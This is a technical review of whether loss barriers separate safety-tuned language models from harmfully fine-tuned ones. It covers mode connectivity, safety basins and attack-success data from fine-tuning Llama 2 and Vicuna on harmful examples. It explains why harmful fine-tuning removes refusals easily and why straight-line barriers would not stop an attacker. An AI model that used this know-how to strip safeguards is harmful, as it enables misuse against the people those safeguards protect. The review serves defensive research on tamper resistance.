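# Are safety-tuned and harmfully fine-tuned language models separated by loss barriers?

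## What a loss barrier is, and which loss the question concerns

A loss barrier is a rise in a neural network's error along a path from one setting of its weights to another. The weights are the numbers that determine the network's output for a given input, and a large language model has billions of them. The loss measures how badly the network does on a given set of examples. For a language model, it is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token (a word or a piece of one) that actually comes next in a text. Training lowers the loss by gradient descent, in which a program works out which small change to the weights would reduce the loss fastest, makes that change, and repeats this many thousands of times. If every setting of the weights is a place on a map and the loss is the altitude there, training is a walk downhill. The terms "basin", "valley"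 and "ridge" come from this picture. It is useful but can mislead a little, because a map has two dimensions and the space of weights has billions, so there are many more ways around an obstacle.

Developers first pretrain a chat model on a very large body of text, which gives it its general abilities. They then train it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. A model trained to refuse in this way is called safety-tuned. Some developers publish their model's weights, and anyone can download such an open-weight model and train it further. Harmful fine-tuning is further training on examples of a model complying with harmful requests, and a short run of it can remove the refusals.

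The question is how the loss changes between two sets of weights, a safety-tuned set A and a harmfully fine-tuned set B. Training from A to B might have to pass through a region of high loss, called a loss barrier, or the loss might fall gradually the whole way. Or A might lie in a flat region, which researchers call a safety basin, where random changes to the weights leave refusal intact until they reach an edge. The answer matters to anyone who hopes to release weights that resist tampering, because a developer could try to make a barrier higher.

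### Straight lines, bent lines and shared ancestry

A and B have the same architecture, so one can mix them number by number. Linear interpolation does this with the formula

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)A + λB

where λ runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 0.25 every weight is three parts A to one part B. Nobody has trained these blends. A researcher builds them, runs them on test examples and plots the loss against λ. If no significant barrier shows up on the line, the two models are linearly mode connected (a "mode" here is a trained solution).

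Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) developed the standard test in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They partly trained a network, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the data in a different random order. They then evaluated 30 blends on the line between the two finished networks, and treated a rise in error of less than about two percentage points as noise. In standard image classifiers, the copies were linearly connected if they had shared even a fairly short early stretch of training. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the experiment on another classifier and reports the same result, with average loss along the line being lower when the copies split later.

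Loss barriers can be large between models that share only an architecture. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, interpolated between independently trained versions of Pythia, a family of open language models. The barrier fell from 9.89 for models with 14 million weights to 4.60 for models with a billion. Even the lower barrier is severe, because with natural logarithms a rise of 4.60 leaves the correct next token with about a hundredth of the probability it had before, on a geometric average.

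Much of that height, though, arises only because different sets of weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, allow many more changes of this kind, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into four classes. Li and Shen searched for function-preserving changes that brought the weights of a pair of billion-weight Pythia models closer together, and the barrier fell from 4.60 to 0.23. The method worked less well on a pair of OLMo models with seven billion weights, which kept a much higher barrier than Pythia models of similar size.

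A straight line is also a strict test of connectivity. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, distinguish it from mode connectivity in the wider sense, which requires only some continuous path of low loss. Earlier researchers had found such paths between independently trained image classifiers, and Yao and colleagues found them between image generators as well. For small language models of the GPT-2 type, *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports that a bent path, combined with alignment, reduced a barrier from about 0.4 to about 0.05. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, did not consider curved paths, partly because earlier work suggests that such paths may trivially connect most or all minima. A barrier on the straight line is therefore rather weak evidence that two models lie in separate regions.

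Models fine-tuned from one checkpoint (a saved set of weights) are the easy case because they have the same neurons in the same order, so nothing needs realigning, and fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short distance. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) took an image network pretrained on photographs and fine-tuned it twice on each of several new tasks, including reading chest X-rays. They found no barrier between the two fine-tuned copies, but they did find one between two networks trained from scratch on the same task, even when both started from identical random weights. On one task, the fine-tuned pair ended up 193 units apart in weight space, compared with 815 for the pair trained from scratch.

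A and B are even more closely related, since training towards B started from A. This suggests a low barrier or none, but the analogy is loose because the paired networks in that experiment were learning the same task, whereas A and B have learned opposite responses to the same requests. Barriers also appear between some ordinary fine-tunes. Kwok and colleagues made two copies of a model, slightly changed the weights of one, trained both on the same data in the same order, and measured the barrier between the results. For BERT, an older language model, more pretraining did not reliably make fine-tuning more stable, and on two of five tasks the most heavily pretrained checkpoint gave the largest barriers. OLMo, fine-tuned on mathematics problems, also became less stable with longer pretraining. In the language models, distance had little or no correlation with barrier height. A barrier can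 also appear between networks that do equally well on one task by different mechanisms.

### Three ways to measure the height

Write L(λ) for the loss of the blend at λ. Researchers have measured a barrier in at least three ways.

- **Peak minus mean:** max L(λ) − ½[L(0) + L(1)]. Frankle and colleagues used this version, as did Li and Shen.
- **Height above the chord:** the largest value of L(λ) − [(1 − λ)L(0) + λL(1)]. The bracket is the straight line that joins the two endpoint losses on the plot. Theus and colleagues and Kwok and colleagues used this one.
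- **Peak over the worse end:** max L(λ) − max[L(0), L(1)]. This follows the rule of Xing, Arpit and colleagues (2018), in *A Walk with SGD*, who counted a barrier only where the loss between two points exceeded the loss at both. They applied the rule to consecutive steps of a training run, not to finished models.

The three numbers are equal when the two ends have the same loss, and Theus and colleagues' definition of linear mode connectivity requires comparable endpoint losses. For a safety-tuned and a harmfully fine-tuned model, the choice among them matters a great deal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. It is a rate and not a loss, but a developer would count it as error, and it can be used in the same formulas.

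| Invented data | λ = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability loss | 2.00 | 2.01 | 2.02 | 2.02 | 2.03 |
| Attack success (%) | 2 | 3 | 10 | 80 | 97 |

| Barrier by each formula | Capability loss | Attack success (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak minus mean | 0.015 | 47.5 |
| Height above the chord | 0.005 | 6.75 |
| Peak over the worse end | 0 | 0 |

Neither curve has a peak between its endpoints. Attack success only rises, from 2 percent to 97 percent, yet the peak-minus-mean formula gives a "barrier" of 47.5 points. When a curve moves in only one direction, its peak is an endpoint, so the formula always gives half the gap between the endpoints. The result reflects how different the two models are, which was already known.

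The chord formula gives 6.75 points because attack success at λ = 0.75 is 80 percent and the chord there is at 73.25. If refusals are counted as the error instead, as an attacker would count them, the curve becomes 98, 97, 90, 20, 3. It carries the same information, but the maximum height above the chord rises to 39.5 points, at the midpoint. The formula has picked up a bend, where a long flat stretch is followed by a steep drop. *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* (Vlaar and Frankle, 2021) treats a plateau as a separate shape from a barrier. This report should also name them separately, because a plateau that ends in a steep drop would call for a different defence than a barrier would.

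Measuring the peak loss above the worse endpoint comes closest to the everyday sense of a ridge, and it gives zero whichever way refusal is scored. But it can miss a rise partway along the line. If the loss at evenly spaced points is 5, 2, 4 and 1, no point is worse than the start, so the formula gives zero. Yet a descent along that line would get stuck at 2, because the loss must rise by 2 before it can fall to 1. The safest practice is to publish the whole curve with both endpoint values.

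The highest loss sampled along the curve is a lower bound on the true maximum, since a narrow peak can fall between two neighbouring values of λ. Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, call the spacing "a decisive factor" and add that the smoothness of these curves, though often observed, has no formal proof. Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023) used 11 points in *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, while Frankle and colleagues used 30.

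A grid with steps of 0.25, like the invented one above, would miss an effect that recent work found near the endpoints in image classifiers. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) aligned the neurons of independently trained networks, then interpolated between the networks at 25 evenly spaced values of λ. Accuracy rose slightly just inside each endpoint before falling towards the middle. At λ of about 0.1, networks sixteen times the standard width gained 0.18 percentage points on average, and networks twice that width gained less. The effect was visible in earlier published plots, but no one had studied it.

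This peak shows that the curve can have a peak or dip within a tenth of the way from an endpoint. Because it is a peak in accuracy, and so a dip in error, it is not evidence that coarse grids have been missing barriers. If the second derivative of the loss along the line never exceeds M in absolute value, then between two samples a distance h apart the loss can rise at most Mh²/8 above the higher of the two. Going from 5 evenly spaced points to 25 reduces this bound by a factor of 36. Nobody knows M in advance for a trained network, so it is practical to sample evenly first and then add points near the ends and wherever the curve changes quickly. In the invented data, most of the change in attack success happens between λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.75, and a five-point grid has no samples inside that interval to show how the change happens.

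### Capability, refusal and compliance

People usually ask about loss barriers between two models that both have low loss on the same task. Here, training gave the safety-tuned model A low loss on refusals and the harmfully fine-tuned model B low loss on harmful answers, and neither is near a minimum of the other's loss. We therefore can't say whether a barrier separates them without specifying the loss, and at least three losses are relevant.

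Capability loss is error on general text or ordinary tasks. If the harmful fine-tune has left general ability intact, both models score well, and the question is the standard one of whether a blend of the two still works as a language model. Interpreting a small barrier still requires knowing how well each model performs. Adilova and colleagues warn that when two models perform very differently, or both perform badly, the absence of a barrier does not mean that the blend performs well.

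Refusal loss is error on producing refusals to harmful requests, and it is low at A and high at B. It has to rise on every path from A to B, straight or curved, because losing the safeguard means getting worse at producing refusals. Compliance loss is error on producing the harmful answers, and it is high at A and low at B. *Antibody* (2026), a paper on defending models against harmful fine-tuning, uses the same contrast when it says that a safety-tuned model given a harmful prompt should assign a higher probability to the refusal than to the harmful completion. Raising the probability of harmful answers leaves less for refusals. If a model begins its reply with the first word of a harmful answer nine times in ten, a refusal can begin at most one reply in ten, and the loss on the refusal's first word is at least −ln 0.1, or about 2.3.

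Attack success is a coarser measure than either of these losses, and it can change abruptly while the loss changes gradually. Suppose a model always gives the likelier of two replies, and at A the refusal is twenty times as likely as the harmful answer. As λ grows, this ratio falls evenly on a logarithmic scale until it reaches one to twenty at B. Attack success on this request stays at zero up to the midpoint, where the ratio passes one, and then jumps to 100 percent. Averaging over many requests with slightly different crossing points gives an S-shaped curve much like 2, 3, 10, 80, 97.

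### Why a ridge on the straight line would not stop an attacker

Someone who fine-tunes a model does not travel along the straight line to B. The endpoint is unknown at the start, and training follows the local slope of the loss on its own examples, which in this case is compliance loss. In the limit of very small steps, with the gradient computed on all the examples, the loss changes at the rate

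dL/dt = −|∇L|²

where ∇L is the gradient, the vector of slopes with respect to each weight. The right-hand side is never positive, so the loss never rises on the way. If harmful fine-tuning has steadily lowered compliance loss from A to B, then the route it took is itself a path with no large barrier in that loss. It makes no difference what the straight line between the same two points looks like. *Antibody* documents the ordinary version of this descent: standard fine-tuning on a mixture of benign and harmful examples lowers the loss on both.

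The straight line between two points on the same training run can cross a loss barrier, even when training went from one to the other without trouble. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, saved image classifiers at many steps during training and interpolated from each saved state to the final weights of the same run, measuring loss on test data at 100 points along each line. For two of the networks, barriers appeared on lines starting from about step 16 of 62,560. For ResNet-50, a larger network trained on ImageNet photographs, they appeared from about step 256 of 112,590 and disappeared only after step 50,000. These networks were still early in training from random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from weights that are far more settled. The experiment therefore shows that such barriers can occur, but not how often they occur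 between A and B.

The height of a straight-line barrier also depends on the training settings. In a small network with one hidden layer, Altıntaş and colleagues measured an error barrier of 2.9 percent between two runs that used Adam, a common training algorithm, at a high learning rate (step size). Increasing the learning rate gradually to that level reduced the barrier to 0.2 percent, and plain gradient descent produced almost no barrier. Anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model can choose these settings, so a barrier found with one fine-tune may not appear with another.

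The descent argument holds only approximately for real training, which takes finite steps. A step of size η along the negative gradient g changes the loss by roughly −η|g|² + ½η²gᵀHg, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. When the curvature along g is large compared with 1/η, the second term outweighs the first and the loss goes up. Each step also uses the gradient of a small random batch of examples, so it can raise the loss on the full training set. A falling training curve is therefore good evidence against a large barrier, but it doesn't rule out small ones that the run stepped across.

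Xing and colleagues looked for barriers between consecutive training steps by measuring the loss at ten points between each pair. In one image classifier, training crossed no barriers during the first and tenth passes through the data, 5 during the twenty-fifth and 13 during the hundredth, out of 450 steps each time. The barriers it crossed late in training were low compared with the loss at that stage. The weights were bouncing between the walls of a valley, and large steps kept them high enough above its floor to pass over the many bumps there. This is a problem for a defender, because a careful measurement would detect a low ridge along the valley floor, but the ridge would not stop fine-tuning with a large learning rate.

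Noise can also help the defender. *Entropic Confinement* argues that low-loss regions can contain entropic barriers, where the loss stays low along a path but its curvature changes, and noise tends to keep training away from the sharply curved stretches. Measuring only the loss between two models would not reveal such a barrier.

The argument applies only where a harmful fine-tune has succeeded, so it cannot show that every safety-tuned model has a path along which compliance loss falls. A model hardened against tampering might start where the gradient is close to zero or the curvature forces very small steps, and a training run that stalls there traces no path to B. The argument also covers only compliance loss. The attacker's training does not minimise capability loss, which may rise while compliance loss falls, leaving the attacker with a model that answers harmful requests, but badly.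 Whether that happens depends on capability along the training path, which measurements on the straight line from A to B do not cover.

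## Earlier evidence from networks that solve one task in different ways

Two networks can perform equally well on a task but solve it in different ways. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers found loss barriers between some such pairs. Those results are the main reason to expect a barrier between a safety-tuned model and a harmfully fine-tuned one, because the two may be equally good at ordinary work and differ mainly in how they respond to harmful requests.

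### Text classifiers with equal scores and different habits

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model judges whether the first sentence implies the second. The runs differed only in the order of the data and the random starting weights of a small output layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on MNLI, but their results varied widely on HANS, a test built to expose shortcuts such as answering yes whenever the two sentences share all their words. That shortcut fails on "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge".

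Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, interpolated between every pair of these models in steps of 0.1 and measured the loss on 512 MNLI examples. The models fell into two clusters, with low barriers within each cluster and higher ones between them. Although the clustering used only MNLI losses, it also separated the models by their HANS results. The 12 models in the smaller cluster got 9.6 percent of the word-overlap pairs right on average, compared with 30.1 percent in the larger one. Juneja and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 models that detect duplicate questions and 48 that judge whether a sentence is grammatical. In the table, 1 is a perfect score in every row, and the smaller grammar cluster contains only one model.

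| Trained on | Tested on | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | MNLI | 0.844 | 0.839 |
| MNLI | HANS word-overlap pairs | 0.301 | 0.096 |
| Duplicate questions | Same dataset | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| Duplicate questions | Questions with reordered words | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| Grammar | Same sources | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| Grammar | New sources | 0.537 | 0.576 |

To find the clusters, Juneja and colleagues used a measure they call the convexity gap, which is the largest height of the loss above a chord joining the losses at any two points on the line. In the earlier example, with losses of 5, 2, 4 and 1, the largest height above the full chord is about 1.67. The convexity gap is 2.5, because the chord from the second point to the last is at 1.5 where the loss is 4.

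Mismatched neurons probably don't explain these barriers. When Juneja and colleagues ran a method that realigns the neurons of independently trained networks, it left these models' neurons in place. Other results weaken the link between barriers and strategies seen on HANS. On duplicate questions, the ordinary score separated the clusters better than the diagnostic test did, so the smaller cluster may just contain slightly worse models. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but more pretraining, had barriers of similar size and no clear clusters. Training the output layer alone before the rest of the network also dramatically shrank the gaps between BERT models.

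The basins seemed to trap some training runs. As training on duplicate questions continued, models near the middle of a cluster moved closer to its centre, while some near the boundary drifted into the larger cluster. This may not help a defender, because every run minimised the same loss throughout. A harmful fine-tune uses new examples and so has a different loss surface, on which the old basin may not be a basin.

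### Planted cues and shared invariances

Juneja and colleagues had to infer each model's strategy from a diagnostic test. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023), Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues defined what it means for two strategies to differ and then built image classifiers whose strategies they could control.

Their definition of mechanistic similarity considers changes to one attribute of an input, such as the background of a photograph, with everything else held fixed. A model is invariant to a change if the change does not raise its loss, and two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same changes. A classifier that recognises cows by their shape is dissimilar to one that recognises them by the grass behind them, because replacing the grass with another background raises only the second classifier's loss.

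In one experiment, Lubana and colleagues added a box three pixels wide to the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. The box's position revealed the correct answer. Networks trained on these images learned to use the box, because that is easier than recognising the object, while networks trained without boxes learned to use the photograph. A barrier lay on the straight line between the two kinds of network, even after the researchers realigned the neurons, but a simple curved path avoided it.

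They then trained networks on images with boxes, fine-tuned them on images without boxes, and interpolated between the weights from before and after fine-tuning. With a small or medium learning rate, the two sets of weights were usually linearly connected on images with boxes, and both networks still responded to the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the fine-tuned network no longer responded to the box. A barrier also appeared, even at a small learning rate, if every image in the original training had a reliable box. Such a network had learned nothing about the photographs, so fine-tuning had to build a new mechanism.

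Ordinary accuracy can hide a mechanism that fine-tuning has left in place. In one test, 60 percent of the original training images had a box that indicated the answer, and Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned the network on 2,500 images without boxes. It then scored 75.7 percent on box-free images, so it could use the photograph alone. But when they kept the box and replaced the photograph with one of another object, the network still gave the answer indicated by the box 83.4 percent of the time.

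Lubana and colleagues removed this reliance by deliberately training for a barrier. Their method adds one term that raises the loss on boxed images at random points along the line between the new and original weights, and another that makes the network's internal features similar with and without the box. In the same test, the network was 74.1 percent accurate on box-free images and followed a misleading box only 8.75 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Training moved the network from the original weights to the new ones even though there was a barrier on the line between them.

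The direction of the claim matters for refusal. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two minimisers of the same loss cannot be linearly connected, even after allowing for symmetries such as reordered neurons, then their mechanisms differ. They prove this for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data and support it with experiments elsewhere. It is equivalent to the claim that networks with the same mechanisms have no barrier between them. It does not follow that networks with different mechanisms must have one. A linear model gives a counterexample. If W₁x = y and W₂x = y on all the training data, then

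[(1 − λ)W₁ + λW₂]x = y

for every λ, however differently W₁ and W₂ use the input. An earlier workshop paper, *A Mechanistic Lens on Mode Connectivity*, had stated the link the other way round, as linearly connected models being mechanistically similar. The 2023 paper treats exceptions to that as possible but mainly theoretical.

Predicting a loss barrier between a safety-tuned model A and a harmfully fine-tuned model B means inferring it from a difference between the models, and that inference has exceptions. A and B almost certainly differ under the invariance definition, since making a request harmful changes whether A answers it but has little effect on whether B does. However, the conjecture doesn't imply that this difference produces a barrier. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) derives new theoretical cases in which linear connectivity fails, but these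 cases don't show that it does either.

### A barrier in robustness but not in ordinary loss

In the experiments on text classifiers and planted cues, the barrier appeared in a loss that both models had learned to keep low. For A and B, the closest counterpart is capability loss. Harmful requests correspond to HANS, the test on which the text classifiers disagreed. These results therefore suggest that capability loss would rise between A and B, and that blends of the two would handle ordinary text worse than either model does.

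Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, found a different arrangement. They studied adversarial training, in which a network learns from images that carry tiny changes chosen to make it fail. They joined pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers with the curve

φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the two networks and θ is a third set of weights, trained to keep the ordinary loss low along the curve. They then attacked nine evenly spaced networks on it, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range.

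Ordinary loss had no barrier on any of the curves. Robustness loss, the error on attacked images, peaked between a normally trained network and an adversarially trained one. It also peaked between two adversarially trained networks, which is cleaner evidence of a barrier because both ends had low robustness loss. The curves were not trained for robustness, so the networks along them could become less robust without any increase in ordinary loss. *Bridging Models to Defend* (2023) reports a similar failure between two networks trained to resist different types of attack. The networks on the path between them resisted neither attack well.

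Zhao and colleagues also trained curves on attacked images. This removed the robustness barrier between two adversarially trained networks, but not the one between a normal and an adversarially trained network. The second pair is the closest analogue to A and B, because only one of its networks has the protective behaviour. Its barrier is weaker evidence than a low path would have been, because the search may have been too narrow to find such a path.

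A trained-in behaviour can also vanish a short way along a path. Zhao and colleagues took two networks with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network give a chosen answer whenever a small white patch appears in the image. The backdoor worked almost every time in both. They trained a curve between the networks on 2,500 clean images. A tenth of the way along it, accuracy on clean images was 88 percent and the backdoor worked 1.1 percent of the time. When they instead added random noise, scaled to the difference between the two networks, to one of them, clean accuracy fell to 21 percent and the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time. The direction of a change in the weights can therefore matter much more than its size.

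### Fine-tuned models that stay connected

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights usually have no barrier between them. Neyshabur and colleagues found none between their fine-tuned image networks, and they also compared the networks' features. On a scale where 1 means identical, feature similarity partway through the network was 0.61 for two networks fine-tuned on chest X-rays and 0.0004 for two trained from scratch. The fine-tuned networks also made similar mistakes. This fits Lubana and colleagues' conjecture, under which networks that reuse the same inherited features are unlikely to be separated by a barrier.

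Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, tested 24 points between pairs of fine-tuned copies of the language model T5. The copies stayed well connected when the researchers changed the order of the data, added different random noise to the starting weights, or trained the copies on separate halves of MNLI. Adapters, which are small trainable modules inserted into a frozen model, were less well connected. When they started from different random weights, performance dropped significantly between them, although a curved path avoided the drop. The researchers also retrained RoBERTa from scratch and fine-tuned copies from checkpoints saved during pretraining. After 6,250 steps of pretraining, about 5 percent of the computation used to train BERT, performance no longer dropped between fine-tuned copies.

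Qin and colleagues also compared models fine-tuned on different datasets, which brings their work closer to A and B. MNLI performance fell almost steadily and ANLI performance rose along the line from a model fine-tuned on MNLI to one fine-tuned on ANLI, a harder dataset of the same kind of problem. No blend was significantly worse than both endpoints. When they paired an MNLI model with one fine-tuned on a sentiment task, each did about as well as guessing on the other's task. They call such models disconnected, but the term here describes the difference in performance between the endpoints, not a loss barrier between them. In models with enough pretraining, they found no stretch of the line where performance was poor on both tasks.

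In *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022) provide the nearest precedent for opposite responses to the same prompts. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 Large on positive film reviews and another on negative ones. They interpolated between the two models' weights, generated text from the resulting models, and used a larger model, GPT-2 XL, to measure how predictable the text was. They found no barrier in this measure. The share of positive text rose smoothly from the negative model to the positive one, and it kept rising when they continued past the positive model. As a control, they interpolated between two smaller models that had the same architecture but were pretrained separately, and the resulting models failed at basic language modelling.

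Rofin and colleagues explain the result by the short distance that fine-tuning moves the weights. Close to the pretrained weights θ₀, a smooth function f of the weights is nearly linear:

f(θ) ≈ f(θ₀) + ∇f(θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀)

If this approximation holds for the scores that the network gives to each possible next token, then blending two sets of weights blends their scores in the same proportions. The usual language-model loss is a convex function of those scores, so the blend's loss cannot exceed the corresponding weighted average of the two original losses, and there is no barrier. A barrier can appear only if fine-tuning moves the weights beyond the region where the approximation works. The GPT-2 experiment was less likely to move them that far because it used the lowest of the three learning rates that Rofin and colleagues tried.

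*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) blends the "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions of a language model, and justifies this by assuming that they are linearly connected. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that blends of independently trained networks steadily improve as the networks get wider, until the blends match the originals without any realignment. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* proves that in narrow networks, different training algorithms can reach solutions separated by a loss barrier. Barriers between versions of a much larger chat model may therefore be lower than those found in BERT and small image classifiers.

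### Two predictions for refusal

Whether A and B resemble the disconnected pairs or the connected ones depends on what harmful fine-tuning does inside the model. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities and usually learned a thin "wrapper" over them. A few steps of further training on a relevant task brought the hidden capability back. They warn that fine-tuning on a superficially unrelated task could accidentally remove a safety wrapper. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) similarly concludes from several studies that refusal training may be easy to undo if it makes only shallow edits.

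But harmful fine-tuning may do more than remove a wrapper. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) treats refusing and producing harmful answers as separate mechanisms. It describes benign fine-tuning as removing part of the refusal behaviour without explicitly teaching harmful responses. Fine-tuning on harmful examples, it says, explicitly reteaches the mechanism that produces harmful responses, although the underlying knowledge stays intact. The fine-tune could then have more to rebuild if the developer had damaged that mechanism as well as adding refusals.

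If harmful fine-tuning builds a new mechanism, the planted-cue experiments suggest a barrier. Capability loss should rise somewhere on the straight line from A to B, as the loss on boxed images did when the network had to learn to use photographs. If harmful fine-tuning only switches off refusal, or bypasses it and reuses an existing ability, there should be no barrier, and capability loss should stay nearly flat from A to B while attack success climbs.

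## Llama 2 and Vicuna: how far the weights can move before refusal fails

A chat model can keep refusing harmful requests after fairly large random changes to its weights, yet stop refusing after training on ten harmful examples. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) report both results in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, which introduced the term "safety basin". They measured attack success at weight settings around four open-weight chat models with seven or eight billion weights each (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna), and at settings between safety-tuned models and models that comply with harmful requests.

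### Random directions

To move a model in a random direction, Peng and colleagues drew a random number for every weight, scaled the numbers, and added them to the weights. They then plotted

f(α) = S(θ + αd̂)

where θ is the original set of weights, d̂ is the scaled random direction, α is the size of the move and S is attack success. They did the scaling one layer at a time. If θᵢ is the weights of layer i and dᵢ the random numbers for that layer, then

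d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) ‖θᵢ‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. At α = 0.1, every layer therefore moves by a tenth of its own length. This makes plots for different models comparable. A network can often compute the same function with larger weights in one layer and smaller weights in another, and a fixed amount of noise would disturb the small weights more.

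The plots run from α = −0.5 to 0.5 in 20 steps. At each step, the researchers gave the perturbed model the first 80 of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard list. Attack success stayed at its original level close to the original weights, but further out refusal failed completely, and the change was "as steep as a step function". All four models had such a basin, both along single random directions and on planes spanned by two of them, though its width and depth varied. The 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion-weight one. Since neighbouring points are about 0.05 apart, the apparent step could be a slope up to about that wide.

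General ability changed more gradually. Peng and colleagues tested Llama 2 on three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and accuracy did not drop abruptly in any of them. Algebra accuracy had a peak at α = 0.2, away from the original weights. They also measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on 80 ordinary prompts. It stayed low until α passed about 0.4 in either direction, including where attack success was high. In one direction, at α = −0.25, the model solved a word problem correctly and also complied with a harmful request. At ±0.5 it answered both prompts with nonsense. Refusal failed well before fluency in that direction, so there was no barrier of capability loss at the edge of the basin. However, the direction was random, so this result may not hold for harmful fine-tuning, which does not move the weights at random.

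### Towards models that comply

Peng and colleagues interpolated between the weights of pretrained Llama 2, which has no refusal training, and those of the chat version, extending the line a little past both models. Because the two models expect prompts in different formats, the researchers ran the test once with plain text and once with the chat format. The chat model was much safer in both. With the chat format, attack success stayed level near the chat model and rose farther away. This surprised the researchers, because the ease of removing refusal by fine-tuning had suggested that attack success might rise as soon as the weights moved away from the chat model.

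The same plot exposed a weakness in the scoring. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it contained typical refusal phrases. In the chat format, the pretrained model sometimes repeated its system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. The scoring method counted these replies as refusals, so the pretrained model's attack success was below 100 percent.

For the harmful fine-tunes, they trained all the weights of Llama 2 and Vicuna on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. They trained another copy of each on 100 harmful examples mixed with 100 safe ones. The table gives the attack success rate (%) on all 520 requests.

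| Model | Before | 10 harmful | 50 harmful | 100 harmful | 100 harmful + 100 safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.2 | 85.2 | 90.2 | 95.4 | 0.2 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 2.5 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 96.7 | 1.2 |

Three sets of weights define a plane, and Peng and colleagues mapped the one that contains the Llama 2 chat model θ, its 100-example harmful fine-tune θ′ and its mixed fine-tune θ″. The two directions from the chat model are d₁ = θ′ − θ and d₂ = θ″ − θ. These need not be at right angles, so the researchers removed the part of d₂ that points along d₁,

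d₂ − (d₁ᵀd₂ / ‖d₁‖²) d₁

and rescaled the result to the length of d₁. On the resulting map, the mixed fine-tune lies inside the basin and the harmful one lies outside it.

They also traced the path of the weights during harmful fine-tuning by saving the model after each of five passes through the data and projecting each copy onto the line from the chat model to the final one. Each pass moved the weights further from the chat model, and they eventually left the basin. The projection shows only how far each copy had moved along that line. A copy from the middle of training could also lie some way off the line, so its attack success may differ from the value plotted at its projected position.

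The researchers conclude that a model stays safe as long as fine-tuning keeps it within the basin. That is nearly true by definition, since the basin is the region where attack success is low. The mixed run is more informative, because it shows that 100 harmful examples need not remove refusal if the training data also contains refusals. A barrier isn't needed to explain this result, because the safe examples add a refusal term to the training loss and so change the direction in which the weights move. Someone who wanted a harmful model would leave those examples out.

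### Why these plots cannot reveal a barrier

Llama 2 complied with none of the 80 requests behind the plots before fine-tuning, and with all of them after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. Attack success can only range from 0 to 100 percent, so no model on the line between these two could score worse than both. The plots can show where refusal fails and how abruptly, but a barrier in attack success, measured as the peak above the worse endpoint, would be zero regardless of the losses along the line.

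These results could also fail to show a ridge in capability loss. Keyword scoring counts any response without refusal phrases as a successful attack, even nonsense, so a blend of the two models that no longer produced sensible text would score the same as one that complied.

Peng and colleagues checked the scoring on Llama 2. They repeated a random-direction plot using Llama Guard 2, a language model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe, and then tested a second set of harmful requests with both the keyword scorer and Llama Guard 2. The basin had a similar shape each time, so it is probably not an artifact of the keywords or AdvBench. These checks covered only random directions, so they don't answer the question about capability loss, which concerns the line to a harmful fine-tune.

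Compliance loss could fall all the way across the basin even though attack success stays at zero there. The researchers had the models choose the likeliest token at every step, so, as in the earlier example of two competing replies, a compliant reply can become more likely without replacing the refusal. If it does, harmful fine-tuning would have a loss gradient to follow even where the plot of attack success is flat.

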